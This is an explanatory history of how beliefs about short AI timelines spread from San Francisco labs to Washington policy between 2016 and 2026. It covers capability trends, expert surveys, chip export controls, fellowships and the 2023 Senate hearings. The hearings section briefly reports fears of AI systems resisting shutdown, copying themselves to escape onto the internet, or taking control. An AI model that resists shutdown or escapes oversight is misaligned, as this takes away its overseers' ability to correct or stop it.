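# How San Francisco beliefs about AI timelines reached Washington, 2016–2026

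## The short-timeline belief and the ways ideas enter Washington

People who work on artificial intelligence use "short timelines" to mean the expectation that AI will match human experts at most mental work within a few years. The belief is common at the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models. Two of the best known, OpenAI and Anthropic, are based in San Francisco. Between 2016 and 2026 the belief spread from there to think tanks, congressional offices, the White House and the national security agencies. Some officials adopted it, some dismissed it, and others mainly took from it a lesson about competition with China.

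Before ChatGPT, a "short" AI timeline was longer than it is now. Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board until 2023, recalled in April 2025 that people with short timelines then argued only for a real chance of extremely advanced AI within 10 or 20 years. Their opponents replied that nothing pointed to it in the next 30. Toner mentions a 2016 post of 8,500 words defending a greater than 10% chance by 2036. By contrast, Forethought's *Broad Timelines* cites Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, as a good example of *long* timelines, and his median date for the full automation of remote work is 2045.

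### The argument and where sceptics leave it

People who expect short timelines argue that AI performance improves predictably with more computing power and better algorithms, and that these trends will continue for some years. They argue that AI systems will then take over AI research itself, and that progress will speed up from that point.

Researchers describe the predictable part of AI progress with scaling laws, which are equations fitted to past training runs. In these equations, a model's error at predicting text falls by roughly the same percentage with each tenfold increase in computing power. Better algorithms have the same effect as more computing power because they reach the same error with less of it. Scaling laws do not measure how useful a given drop in error is in practice, so METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of the tasks a model can finish, measured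 by how long a skilled person would need to do them.

*When AI builds itself* (Favaro and Clark 2026), an Anthropic publication, puts the doubling time for the length of tasks AI can complete at roughly four months, down from seven. Length here means how long a task takes a person. In March 2024 the company's Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks of about four minutes. A year later Claude Sonnet 3.7 could complete tasks of an hour and a half, and a year after that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks of twelve hours. This 180-fold rise in two years is slightly faster than the stated trend. If the trend holds, AI could complete tasks that take a person weeks in 2027.

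Few sceptics dispute the past record. They question whether the trend will continue, since chips, electricity or money could run short, or the abilities still missing could be of a different kind. One reader of Toner's essay responded by citing a survey published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% of researchers did not believe that current approaches would achieve human-level general AI. The survey predates the jump from ninety-minute to twelve-hour tasks, so it is weak evidence of what researchers think now.

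Most of the disagreement is about automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of improving AI. Its end point is "recursive self-improvement", in which a system designs and builds its own successor without help. Favaro and Clark write that this has not happened and is not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions are ready for. Their evidence comes from inside the company, where the average engineer now ships eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025.

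The amount of code merged is a poor proxy for research, because someone still has to decide which experiments are worth running and notice when a line of work is a dead end. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech whom Scientific American quoted in June 2026, said the big companies were "jumping on the 'recursive self-improvement' hype train". Outsiders also have trouble checking such claims. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* concedes that the world cannot see what goes on inside the labs, and proposes that the company publish how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it divides its computing power.

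The idea that progress would then accelerate is much older than the labs. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design better machines, which would set off an "intelligence explosion". In the modern version, people and AI systems work together in a gradual loop. By late 2026 there was some quantitative evidence for it. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio 2026), a sceptical account, describes an assessment that Anthropic commissioned from METR. METR estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that Anthropic's models had gained in one year what would earlier have taken two, and that AI assistance explained 80% of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted the evidence that METR had found most useful, saying it might help competitors.

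Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, judged in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic defines this as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. Cotra added that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

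The argument depends heavily on that "if". AI systems doing research around the clock would still have to wait for experiments to run on a limited stock of chips, and each further gain may be harder to achieve than the last. METR (2025) ran a pilot on the question with the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and forecasters. The participants were eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of prediction. The stated reason for the pilot was that informed people disagreed about what would follow from the same measurements of AI's research ability. Someone can accept every step of the argument before this one and expect very capable AI soon, without expecting it to outrun human institutions within a year or two.

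### Three terms, and one year with several meanings

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans at nearly all mental work. Definitions differ so much that Toner mostly avoids the term. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) gives one of the more exact definitions, a system on the market that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the human labor. But a footnote in the same paper describes AGI as beating the *top* human performance on the vast majority of such tasks and omits the price condition.

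Anthropic prefers the term "powerful AI", meaning AI that is at or above the level of a Nobel prize winner in most fields and can work on its own for long periods. In early 2025 Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, compared it to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thought it could arrive by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly would by 2030. Superintelligence is more capable still, and means AI that is better than the best humans at virtually everything.

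A date means little without its milestone. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) associated 2027 with models that could do the work of an AI researcher. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, associated 2027 with AI that could replace the *best* AI researchers. Amodei associates it with a population of AI geniuses across the sciences. An official who hears the same year from all three could reasonably think they agree.

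Even a single measurement can mislead in this way. METR found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours with a 50% success rate, METR's usual standard. At an 80% success rate, the same model's limit was 3 hours and 6 minutes.

### Insiders and outsiders

Two surveys from 2026 show how far the labs' expectations are from other people's. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, put mostly the same questions to Anthropic's staff and the American public. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the study, describes the method. The polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults between August 11 and 23 through an opt-in online panel and weighted the answers to match the population. An internal poll reached 1,334 employees from every department. Respondents estimated when AI would be able to do each of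 eight tasks, from writing an everyday email to making a Nobel-level discovery, as well as a skilled expert, whether or not anyone then used it.

| August 2026 survey | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of own work AI could do by 2030 | 28% (those with jobs) | 75% |
| Expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of own current work by 2030 | 5% (workers) | over half |
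| Say a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% (those who use AI at work) | 59% |
| US economic growth in 2030 that the median respondent's answers imply | 5.4% | 17.1% |

The two groups largely agreed about what AI can do today. In both, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. Sacher and colleagues think the groups have had different experiences of AI rather than different theories of the economy. That is plausible, given that by August AI agents inside Anthropic were logging six times as many working hours as the employees. *How AI Is Reshaping Work* (Zhou 2026) takes this figure from another of the company's reports. But people who already expect rapid progress are more likely to take a job at a frontier lab, and once there they gain if investors come to share that expectation. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

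The headline figure depends partly on how the survey handled "don't know" answers. Between 12% and 21% of the public chose that answer, depending on the question, and the analysis left them out. Staff did not have that option, though they could skip a question. When Morning Consult repeated the question with 7,613 adults in September, the public's figure had risen from 39% to 44%.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a different kind of outsider about a different milestone, AGI by the demanding definition above. Its panel includes AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters, with a separate sample of the public, and this wave ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100. Assuming it does arrive, the median expert's date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, and the median superforecaster's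 date was 2047.

Multiplying the medians, which is only a rough guide, gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and 20% by 2039, so 2050 should not be read as the year by which these experts think AGI is as likely as not. The question was also indirect, since it asked whether most of the panel would one day *agree* that AGI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute had already revised an earlier report on the panel after readers pointed out an error involving this sort of framing.

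The two surveys' dates can't be compared directly. An AI system could make a Nobel-level discovery and still be bad at much ordinary office work, or too expensive to use for it. A person could therefore consistently answer "by 2030" to Anthropic and "2050" to the institute. The institute's experts gave a median date of 2030 for a narrower milestone, completing eight-hour software tasks with 80% success.

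The outside experts may be underestimating the pace of progress. Their median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours at that success rate, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Mythos Preview reached 3.1 hours on May 8, before the survey closed.

### Soon, dangerous, and first

People in Washington often make three claims together: AI will come soon, it will be dangerous, and the United States must get it first. Each claim requires different evidence, and none follows from another.

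The people who did much of the early research kept at least two of these beliefs apart. Joe Carlsmith worked from 2019 at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, on a team that examined the beliefs behind its grants. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) recalls a summary of the hypotheses under study that mentions no country: "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." Each hypothesis had its own reports, which covered timelines, the speed of the later stages of AI development, economic growth and catastrophic risk, respectively.

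"Soon" is a forecast about technology, while "dangerous" is a claim about what such systems would do or let people do. The main worry in this literature is loss of control, meaning that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their intentions. Amodei's *Confronting and Overcoming the Risks of Powerful AI* opens with a film character who wants to ask an alien civilization how it survived its "technological adolescence" without destroying itself. Many people expect AI to have large effects but don't share this fear. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters thought AI's effect on the United States over 20 years would be positive, compared with 42% of the public, who also expected AI to matter less.

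"First" is a claim about geopolitics. It assumes that the first country to build such AI gains a lasting advantage, that a rival is seriously trying to build it, and that winning is worth the risks of hurrying. Race framing, which presents AI as a contest with China that the United States must win, changes which policies people favor. Anthropic, which believes in "soon" and "dangerous", said in June 2026 that it would bring together governments, researchers and rival companies to determine whether a coordinated slowdown could work. Someone who believes in "soon" and "first" will want more data centers and fewer rules. Export controls, the US limits on selling advanced chips and chip-making tools abroad, appeal to both camps, so an official's support for them is poor evidence of which belief the official holds.

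### Ways in

Some ideas reach government through ordinary conversation. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said in Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) that the company wanted lawmakers to know about recursive self-improvement before they started hearing the phrase in earnest. The more formal routes differ in who controls them and how much of a trace they leave.

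A congressional committee chooses the subject of a hearing and most of the witnesses, who submit written statements and then answer questions. A hearing doesn't change the law, but it puts claims on the public record and gives congressional staff material for bills. Congress can also create a commission by statute and give it members, staff and a deadline. A commission has more time than a hearing, and it sends Congress recommendations, sometimes with legislative text that lawmakers can copy into the annual defense bill.

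Think tanks, which are private research organizations, publish reports that officials can cite, and they employ people who may join the next administration. Fellowships place experts in congressional offices or agencies for a year or more, often with an outside funder paying their salaries. The office gets knowledge it could not otherwise afford. The funder influences which kinds of experts work there, though it does not write the office's policy.

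Agencies also ask for ideas through requests for public comment, which set out questions and a deadline. Companies, academics and private citizens can all reply. Agencies usually publish the replies, so historians can compare a company's wording with later policy. A match does not prove influence, because officials may already have held the view.

The president can act without a new law. An executive order directs federal agencies within the limits of the Constitution and existing statutes, and the next president can revoke it. A national security memorandum gives similar direction on defense, intelligence and foreign policy. Staff of the National Security Council, which coordinates those fields for the president, usually manage the drafting, and parts of the text may stay secret. A few well-placed staff can therefore strongly influence such a document while leaving far less on the public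 record than a witness at a hearing.

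## 2016–2022: Think tanks, fellowships and the first chip controls

Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, few members of Congress had reason to hold an opinion on when AI would match human experts. Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Carlsmith and colleagues had studied timelines, provided much of the money for the few people in Washington who worked on advanced AI. It funded a think tank and later fellowships, and some of the people it supported went on to work in the White House.

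### The Georgetown center

In January 2019, Open Philanthropy recommended a five-year, $55 million grant to Georgetown University to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The center's founder, Jason Matheny, had directed the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. Open Philanthropy published its reasons and doubts in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (2019).

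The foundation expected demands for government action to grow if AI research kept advancing quickly, and it wanted officials to have good advice by then. It did not say when it expected advanced AI to arrive. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, had argued in the report *Technology Roulette* that national security officials cared too much about technological superiority. Open Philanthropy agreed, adding that superiority "is not synonymous with security". A country can be well ahead of its rivals and still have a serious accident or drift into an arms race that nobody chose. The foundation thought the "single-minded pursuit" of superiority could make both much more likely.

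The foundation wanted Matheny to be someone defense and intelligence leaders would listen to. It had asked such leaders about him in confidence and concluded that they found him credible. It also believed that he shared its interest in doing as much good as possible for the money, since he had spent years in global health. It wrote that it would have to reconsider its support if he left.

His founding team came mostly from the security world. William Hannas had been the lead China science and technology analyst at a CIA unit that works from publicly available information, and Michael Sulmeyer had planned cyber policy at the Pentagon. Helen Toner had advised on AI policy at Open Philanthropy and then lived in Beijing to study Chinese AI. One of the center's goals was to track technology in the countries that most interested US policymakers, which meant China would take up much of its time.

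Open Philanthropy worried that CSET might draw attention to AI too early and bring on harmful regulation, but funded it anyway. It added $8 million in January 2021 and $38.9 million that August, bringing its total support to more than $100 million by CSET's count.

### The commission and the "decades away" paragraph

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018 through the annual defense bill. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair, and Matheny was a commissioner.

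In NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (January 2021), the commissioners complained that a computer's victory at Go had shocked other countries into action but not the United States. They thought China could overtake America as "the world's AI superpower" within ten years. They mostly described dangers that already existed in some form, such as faked video, automated hacking and cheap drones of the kind Azerbaijan had just used against Armenia. They also warned that putting AI to work in large organizations was slow and difficult even when the science was settled.

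NSCAI's draft report had one paragraph on AGI. The commissioners wrote that more general AI would have an enormous effect on the economy, society and security, but that breakthroughs were "decades away and in no way guaranteed". They still wanted the United States to study it and work toward it. The final report came out in March 2021. Its technical chapter, *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, kept the draft's heading, "Toward More General Artificial Intelligence", and the first sentence under it.

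The commission believed that America had to be first without believing that AGI would come soon. Race framing in Washington did not depend on short timelines, and it appeared in an official document well before most officials had heard of them. The concern about accidents that had moved Open Philanthropy survived in a milder form. The commissioners called some current systems brittle, asked for rigorous testing and warned that badly designed autonomous weapons could escalate a conflict. But they were concerned about equipment failing in the field, not about losing control of systems more capable than their makers.

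The Georgetown center's influence on the draft is visible in the footnotes. The commissioners cited two of its papers about the near term, one on investment in AI and the other, by Ben Buchanan and colleagues, on how far AI could automate cyberattacks.

In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work wrote that Americans had not yet grappled with how profoundly AI would affect their economy, security and welfare. On March 12, 2021, they and two fellow commissioners presented the commission's recommendations to a joint hearing of two House subcommittees. In *Joint Written Testimony*, Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2021) stressed that they spoke for the whole commission, which included technologists, business executives and academics. Because of that breadth, congressional staff could cite the report without seeming to side with one company or school of thought.

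### Two careers

Matheny directed IARPA from 2015 to 2018. In January 2019 he founded the Georgetown center, where he advised the government from outside, and he also sat on the commission, where he helped write recommendations for Congress. In March 2021, the month of the commission's final report, he joined the Biden White House, where he worked on the same subjects at the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. In July 2022 he became president of RAND, a large research organization that does much of its work for the Pentagon.

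Buchanan took a more academic route. He was teaching at Georgetown's School of Foreign Service and studying cybersecurity and statecraft when he joined the center as a faculty fellow in 2019. His first book, *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, had come out in 2017. He went to the White House in 2021, worked on technology for the National Security Council, and by 2023 was the White House special adviser on AI. Tarun Chhabra, another fellow of the center, had arrived slightly earlier, becoming the council's senior director for technology and national security in January 2021. He held that post when the administration issued its chip controls.

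These moves were a possible route for the center's ideas, but they aren't evidence that any particular idea traveled. A Democratic White House that wanted people who understood both AI and China had few candidates. Matheny had also left for RAND three months before the chip rule appeared.

### From research papers to the October 2022 rule

Chip factories print circuits onto silicon with light. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Older deep ultraviolet immersion machines print coarser patterns, though with effort a factory can use them to print finer ones than their makers intended.

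In an early paper, analysts at CSET identified lithography as a key constraint on China's ability to make chips with features of 45 nanometers or smaller. They suggested that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan coordinate their export controls to keep China dependent on foreign chips for advanced AI.

Khan and Flynn (2020), in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, extended the argument to chip-making tools in general. China was spending tens of billions of dollars on chip factories, but those factories could reach the state of the art only if the United States, Japan and the Netherlands kept selling them equipment. If the three countries refused, China would find it "nearly impossible" to develop or maintain advanced factories for the foreseeable future. It would then have to keep buying its best chips abroad, and the sellers could decide which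 Chinese customers got them. Khan and Flynn justified these restrictions by pointing to the use of chips in advanced weapons and in technologies for surveillance and oppression.

CSET's *Multilateral Controls on Hardware Chokepoints* concedes that the toolmakers would lose a large market in the near term, but predicts that their revenues would recover as the United States and its allies built factories of their own. Khan returned to the subject in January 2021 in CSET's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*. The concern there was partly commercial, that subsidized Chinese firms might displace American and allied ones.

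Two months later the commission recommended much the same policy. It proposed "presumptive denial" of export licenses for tools able to make chips at the "16nm node" and below, as quoted in van Gerven's *US report recommends sinking more ASML exports to China*. Officials would refuse a license unless the applicant gave them a strong reason to grant it. (A node is a generation of chip technology, and smaller numbers are newer.) For finished AI chips, NSCAI asked only for targeted controls and reporting rules, to prevent American products from being used in human rights abuses. The commissioners also wanted the president to issue an executive order stating principles listed in NSCAI's *Technology Protection* (2021), including that controls "will not supplant investment and innovation".

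The Commerce Department acted on October 7, 2022. As set out in Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the new rules had several parts:

- Exporters needed a license to send certain advanced chips, and computers containing them, to China. Some chips made outside the United States also fell under the rule.
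- They needed a license for any covered item going into a Chinese supercomputer.
- They needed a license to supply Chinese factories that made logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometers or below, or memory chips beyond set thresholds. Chinese-owned factories faced a presumption of denial, while officials would judge foreign-owned ones case by case.
- Americans could not help such factories develop or produce chips without a license.

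| | Chip-making tools | Finished AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| CSET, 2020–2021 | Bar exports of advanced tools, together with the Netherlands and Japan | Targeted controls on dangerous users and uses |
| NSCAI, March 2021 | Presume denial for tools that can make 16 nm chips or better, together with the Netherlands and Japan | Targeted controls and reporting, to prevent human rights abuses |
| Commerce Department, October 2022 | Presume denial for Chinese-owned factories making 16 or 14 nm logic chips or better | Licenses for advanced chips going to China and for supercomputer uses |

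The rule's restrictions on tools are close to what the researchers and the commission had proposed. This suggests that they influenced it, but there are other explanations. Most of the industry switched from flat transistors to raised ones at the 16 and 14 nanometer generations, so a drafter who had never read the commission's report might well have drawn the line there too. Restricting tools was not a new idea either. Van Gerven notes that in 2019, before Khan and Flynn published, the Dutch government declined to renew ASML's license to ship EUV machines to China, under American diplomatic pressure.

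On finished chips, the administration went further than its advisers, who had wanted to target dangerous users rather than a whole country. The administration also acted alone, before the Netherlands and Japan had adopted matching controls, though Commerce said it had briefed and consulted allies.

In the announcement, officials gave military and humanitarian reasons for the controls and did not mention AGI. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce office that runs export controls, said China used these chips to build weapons of mass destruction, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses. Alan Estevez, the under secretary in charge, said his "north star" was to keep sensitive technology from China's military, intelligence and security services. Thea Rozman Kendler, an assistant secretary, linked China's aim of leading the world in AI by 2030 to surveillance and military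 modernization.

A speech on September 16, 2022 by Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, comes closer to the thinking of people who expected AI to become decisive. Sullivan said the United States should "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies, where it had previously been content to stay a couple of generations ahead. Arnold & Porter's *US Government Expands Export Controls* (2022) reports that Commerce officials quoted the phrase at a public briefing on October 13 to explain their new approach. The largest possible lead would appeal both to someone who thinks a technology will soon settle the balance of power and to a defense planner who only expects better chips to make better missiles. Sullivan was also talking about memory chips as well as the processors that train AI.

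Officials may have had reasons they did not state publicly. Commerce acted under a 2018 law that allows export controls for national security and foreign policy, so an official who privately expected AGI would still have written about weapons. Buchanan said in a 2025 interview that he expected extraordinarily capable AI within a few years. That does not show he held this view in 2022, when ChatGPT did not yet exist and the military argument was enough to justify the controls. On the published record, AGI helps explain why a foundation funded some of the early research, while ordinary military competition explains how the government used it.

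Open Philanthropy had funded the center partly to make Washington less fixated on technological superiority, but the center's chip papers became a guide to preserving that superiority. The two aims can be reconciled, since a country with a comfortable lead can be careful without falling behind. Khan and Flynn, however, defended the controls as a way to keep dangerous technology from China, which was the argument officials could use.

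The controls worked less well than their supporters had hoped. CSIS (2025), a Washington think tank, describes them as reversing nearly 30 years of trade policy, but notes that Nvidia went on selling China slightly weaker chips that were almost as good for training AI. Commerce tightened the rules in October 2023 to cover many more chips and tools. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) credits US and allied controls with keeping EUV machines out of China and limiting Huawei's output to a fraction of the US-led industry's. But under the 2022 rules, Chinese chipmakers could still buy deep ultraviolet immersion tools and adapt them, even though the commission had named immersion tools explicitly in 2021.

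### Fellowships and the dispute over their funding

Open Philanthropy also paid for fellowships, at first on a small scale. In December 2021 it recommended $246,564 to Georgetown for a fellowship on AI and cybersecurity policy (Open Philanthropy, 2021), followed by another $239,061 in 2022. It filed both grants under "potential risks from advanced AI".

The best-known program belongs to the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Remco Zwetsloot, a former researcher at the Georgetown center, founded in 2022. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* reports that Horizon trains people with technical expertise and helps them find one- or two-year placements in Senate offices, congressional committees, federal departments such as Defense, and think tanks including RAND and Brookings. Most of the fellows in the group it profiled worked on AI or biotechnology,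 and one worked on space. Open Philanthropy was Horizon's first funder and had also backed OpenAI early on. The program was too new to have had much influence on the October 2022 chip rule.

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Fortune (2023) summarized the story as describing a group "covertly wielding influence across Washington" with ties to OpenAI, Anthropic and other leading AI firms. Critics feared that the fellows' interest in long-term risks would distract Congress from more immediate problems. The reporter, Brendan Bordelon, expanded the story into a series. *Catalogue of POLITICO Reports and Other Cited Articles*, a compilation on the forum LessWrong, describes the series as covering the network of nonprofits around AI safety and effective altruism,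 a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Bordelon also investigated RAND's part in drafting Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.

Open Philanthropy listed its grants to Georgetown in a public database and published its own doubts about the largest of them, so "covertly" is too strong a word for the funding. Still, a voter who wrote to a senator about AI would probably have had little idea that a foundation might be paying the person who drafted the reply.

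The charge that the fellows skewed the debate is harder to settle. A dozen fellows is very few among the thousands of people who work for Congress, but hardly any of the others knew much about AI, so a single fellow could matter a great deal to a committee. However, offices that already cared about long-term risks were probably the most eager to take a fellow who shared that concern. Proving the charge would require showing what those offices would have worked on without the fellows.

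Open Philanthropy had justified this kind of spending in 2019 by arguing that government decisions could greatly affect the benefits and risks of AI, so good advice was worth paying for. Its stated fear of premature regulation fits poorly with the idea that it set out to frighten Congress into acting. Founders Pledge, another funder, recommends the program to donors in *Horizon Institute for Public Service* because every fellow who had completed it stayed in policy or public service. Supporters see a supply of experts that the government badly needs, though a critic could use the same figure to argue that temporary placements paid for by one foundation tend to become a permanent presence.

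Export controls are hard to reconcile with the suspicion that the network served the AI companies. The Washington Examiner's critical article *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* puts Open Philanthropy's seed funding for Horizon at $2.9 million and says the institute has deep links to effective altruism. But it also reports that effective altruists tend to side with national security hawks in favor of controls, and contrasts them with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

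## 2023: Extinction warnings reach Congress and the Biden executive order

ChatGPT made advanced AI a routine subject in the Senate. During 2023, committees heard from the head of RAND, the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, and several academics. They were much more definite about what could go wrong than about when it might happen. Late in the year, the White House nevertheless issued a rule aimed at models larger than any then known.

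### April: stolen models and a proposed pause

Jason Matheny, by then RAND's president, testified twice that spring. In his March 8 statement, *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (Matheny 2023), he warned of new cyber weapons, mass disinformation and engineered pathogens worse than anything in nature. He suggested that the government consider tracking where the most powerful computing hardware went and what people used it for. He gave no date for human-level AI. The only future date he mentioned was 2030, when China hoped to be the world's main center of AI innovation.

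Six weeks later, Matheny proposed to a Senate Armed Services subcommittee that the government use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). Companies would have to report AI chip clusters, training runs and models above specified sizes.

The senators were thinking about China and the internet. At the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the State of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Joe Manchin, the chairman, asked how to avoid repeating the mistakes of Section 230, the 1996 law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Mike Rounds, the senior Republican, brought up a March open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, which asked labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Rounds thought a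 pause was the greater risk, because competitors could "leap ahead of us".

Matheny replied that a verifiable international pause would be nearly impossible, and that the best argument for one was that American labs needed time to fix their cybersecurity. When Eric Schmitt asked what kept the witnesses up at night, Matheny named cyber weapons and bioweapons without reliable defenses, most likely built with stolen American models or American chips. That answer gave both senators worried about China and researchers worried about catastrophe a reason to act.

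Senator Gary Peters came closest to giving a timeline. He said that he was not "a robot apocalypse guy", but that economic disruption on the scale of the industrial revolution might take less than a decade this time instead of 150 years.

### May: Altman declines to give a date

On May 16, Sam Altman of OpenAI testified under oath to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee, alongside Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the technology. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024) is the printed record. Altman wanted a federal agency to license the most capable models. Senator Mazie Hirono doubted that any licensing scheme could cover so much, and Altman said he meant later systems, as the field moved toward AGI. On timing, he said, "this may take a long time. I'm not sure." Near the end of the hearing, he said much more capable systems were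 "maybe not super far" away.

Marcus, the sceptic, gave the dated guess about AGI, saying it was not close and loosely suggesting 50 years. When asked about AI that improves itself, he said a lot more of it could come in two years or in twenty.

Richard Blumenthal, the chairman, read Altman his earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs, which was the senator's own "biggest nightmare". Altman went along with this and talked about employment. He called GPT-4 "a tool, not a creature". *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), his written statement, was similarly calm and compared current models to the auto-complete on a phone. After Marcus pointed out that Altman had still not named his worst fear, Altman said it was that the industry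 would "cause significant harm to the world", but he did not describe how.

Most questions were about harms people could already picture. Josh Hawley asked about manipulating voters, Marsha Blackburn about songs in the style of Garth Brooks, Amy Klobuchar about local newspapers and false polling places, and Lindsey Graham about whether injured people could sue. Several senators said Congress had failed on social media and must not fail again. Much of their urgency came from that regret, which did not depend on any belief about AGI.

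John Kennedy came closest to expressing the fears common in San Francisco. He asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might kill everyone, and to propose rules. Altman suggested testing whether a model could copy itself and escape onto the internet. Jon Ossoff asked how a law could define the systems it covered. Altman said the easiest test was the amount of computing power used in training, though he would prefer to measure what a model could do. The White House later used both computing power and capabilities.

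### From one sentence to the July hearing

On May 30 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Signers included Altman, Amodei, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and one member of Congress, Ted Lieu of California.

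The statement was short so that people who disagreed about much else could sign it. It gave no date, did not explain how extinction might happen and recommended no policy. Someone who expected AGI in 2027 and someone who expected it in 2070 could both sign, so the signatures were good evidence that eminent people took the danger seriously, but not of when they expected AGI.

When Blumenthal's subcommittee met again on July 25, he spoke of "potentially even human extinction" and of machines that resist being turned off. He noted that many experts besides the day's witnesses had raised the threat. Ten weeks earlier, he had interpreted much the same warning as a remark about jobs. The statement probably contributed to the change. His private talks with Altman and the witnesses' written testimony, which he had read, may have contributed too.

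The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), the July volume under the same main title, contains three sworn statements about the future:

| Witness | What he said about timing | The danger he attached to it |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | "2 to 3 years" | AI that enables many more people to carry out large biological attacks |
| Yoshua Bengio, University of Montreal | Human-level AI "within a few years or decades" | Loss of control of superhuman AI, as well as deliberate misuse |
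| Stuart Russell, University of California, Berkeley | Many researchers see AGI "on the horizon" | Machines more powerful than people taking control |

Bengio said he and other leading researchers had previously thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away. He was most worried about the short end of the new range, "say, 5 years", because society would need longer than that to prepare. Russell thought language models were only part of what AGI would require. He estimated AGI would be worth at least $14 quadrillion, and called that value a magnet pulling the field forward.

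Amodei divided the risks into short-term, medium-term and long-term, and put autonomous systems that threaten humanity in the last group, without giving a date. His dated forecast was about the misuse of AI to make biological weapons. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity specialists studying steps in making such weapons that people can't learn from Google or textbooks. The models of the time could fill in some of those steps, but unreliably. Extrapolating from this, he saw a "substantial risk" that models would be able to fill in all of them within two to three years. He also said that Anthropic had briefed a number of government officials on the results, which all of them found disquieting.

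Blumenthal had already read the prepared statements when he said in his opening remarks that "a number of you" had put the most severe biological dangers two years away, or perhaps less. In the spoken statements, only Amodei gave a date for biological dangers. Blumenthal had dropped the upper end of Amodei's range and presented a substantial risk as something Congress should expect to see.

Amodei's first recommendation was to secure the chip supply chain so that the United States could keep its lead. He argued that this lead would give the country "breathing room" to impose strict standards on its own companies. An official could easily remember the goal of keeping the lead and forget the standards it was meant to make possible.

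Blumenthal's first question was about the 2024 election. Hawley first asked how much of Anthropic Google owned, and Amodei guessed a share in the "low double digits". Accounts of the hearing differ according to their writers' interests. *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), from Senator Josh Hawley's office, lists supply chains, the offshoring of jobs and Big Tech's role in smaller AI firms. The Center for AI Policy, which wanted regulation, praises the "substantive discussion of existential risks" in *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023).

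### What became of the biological forecast

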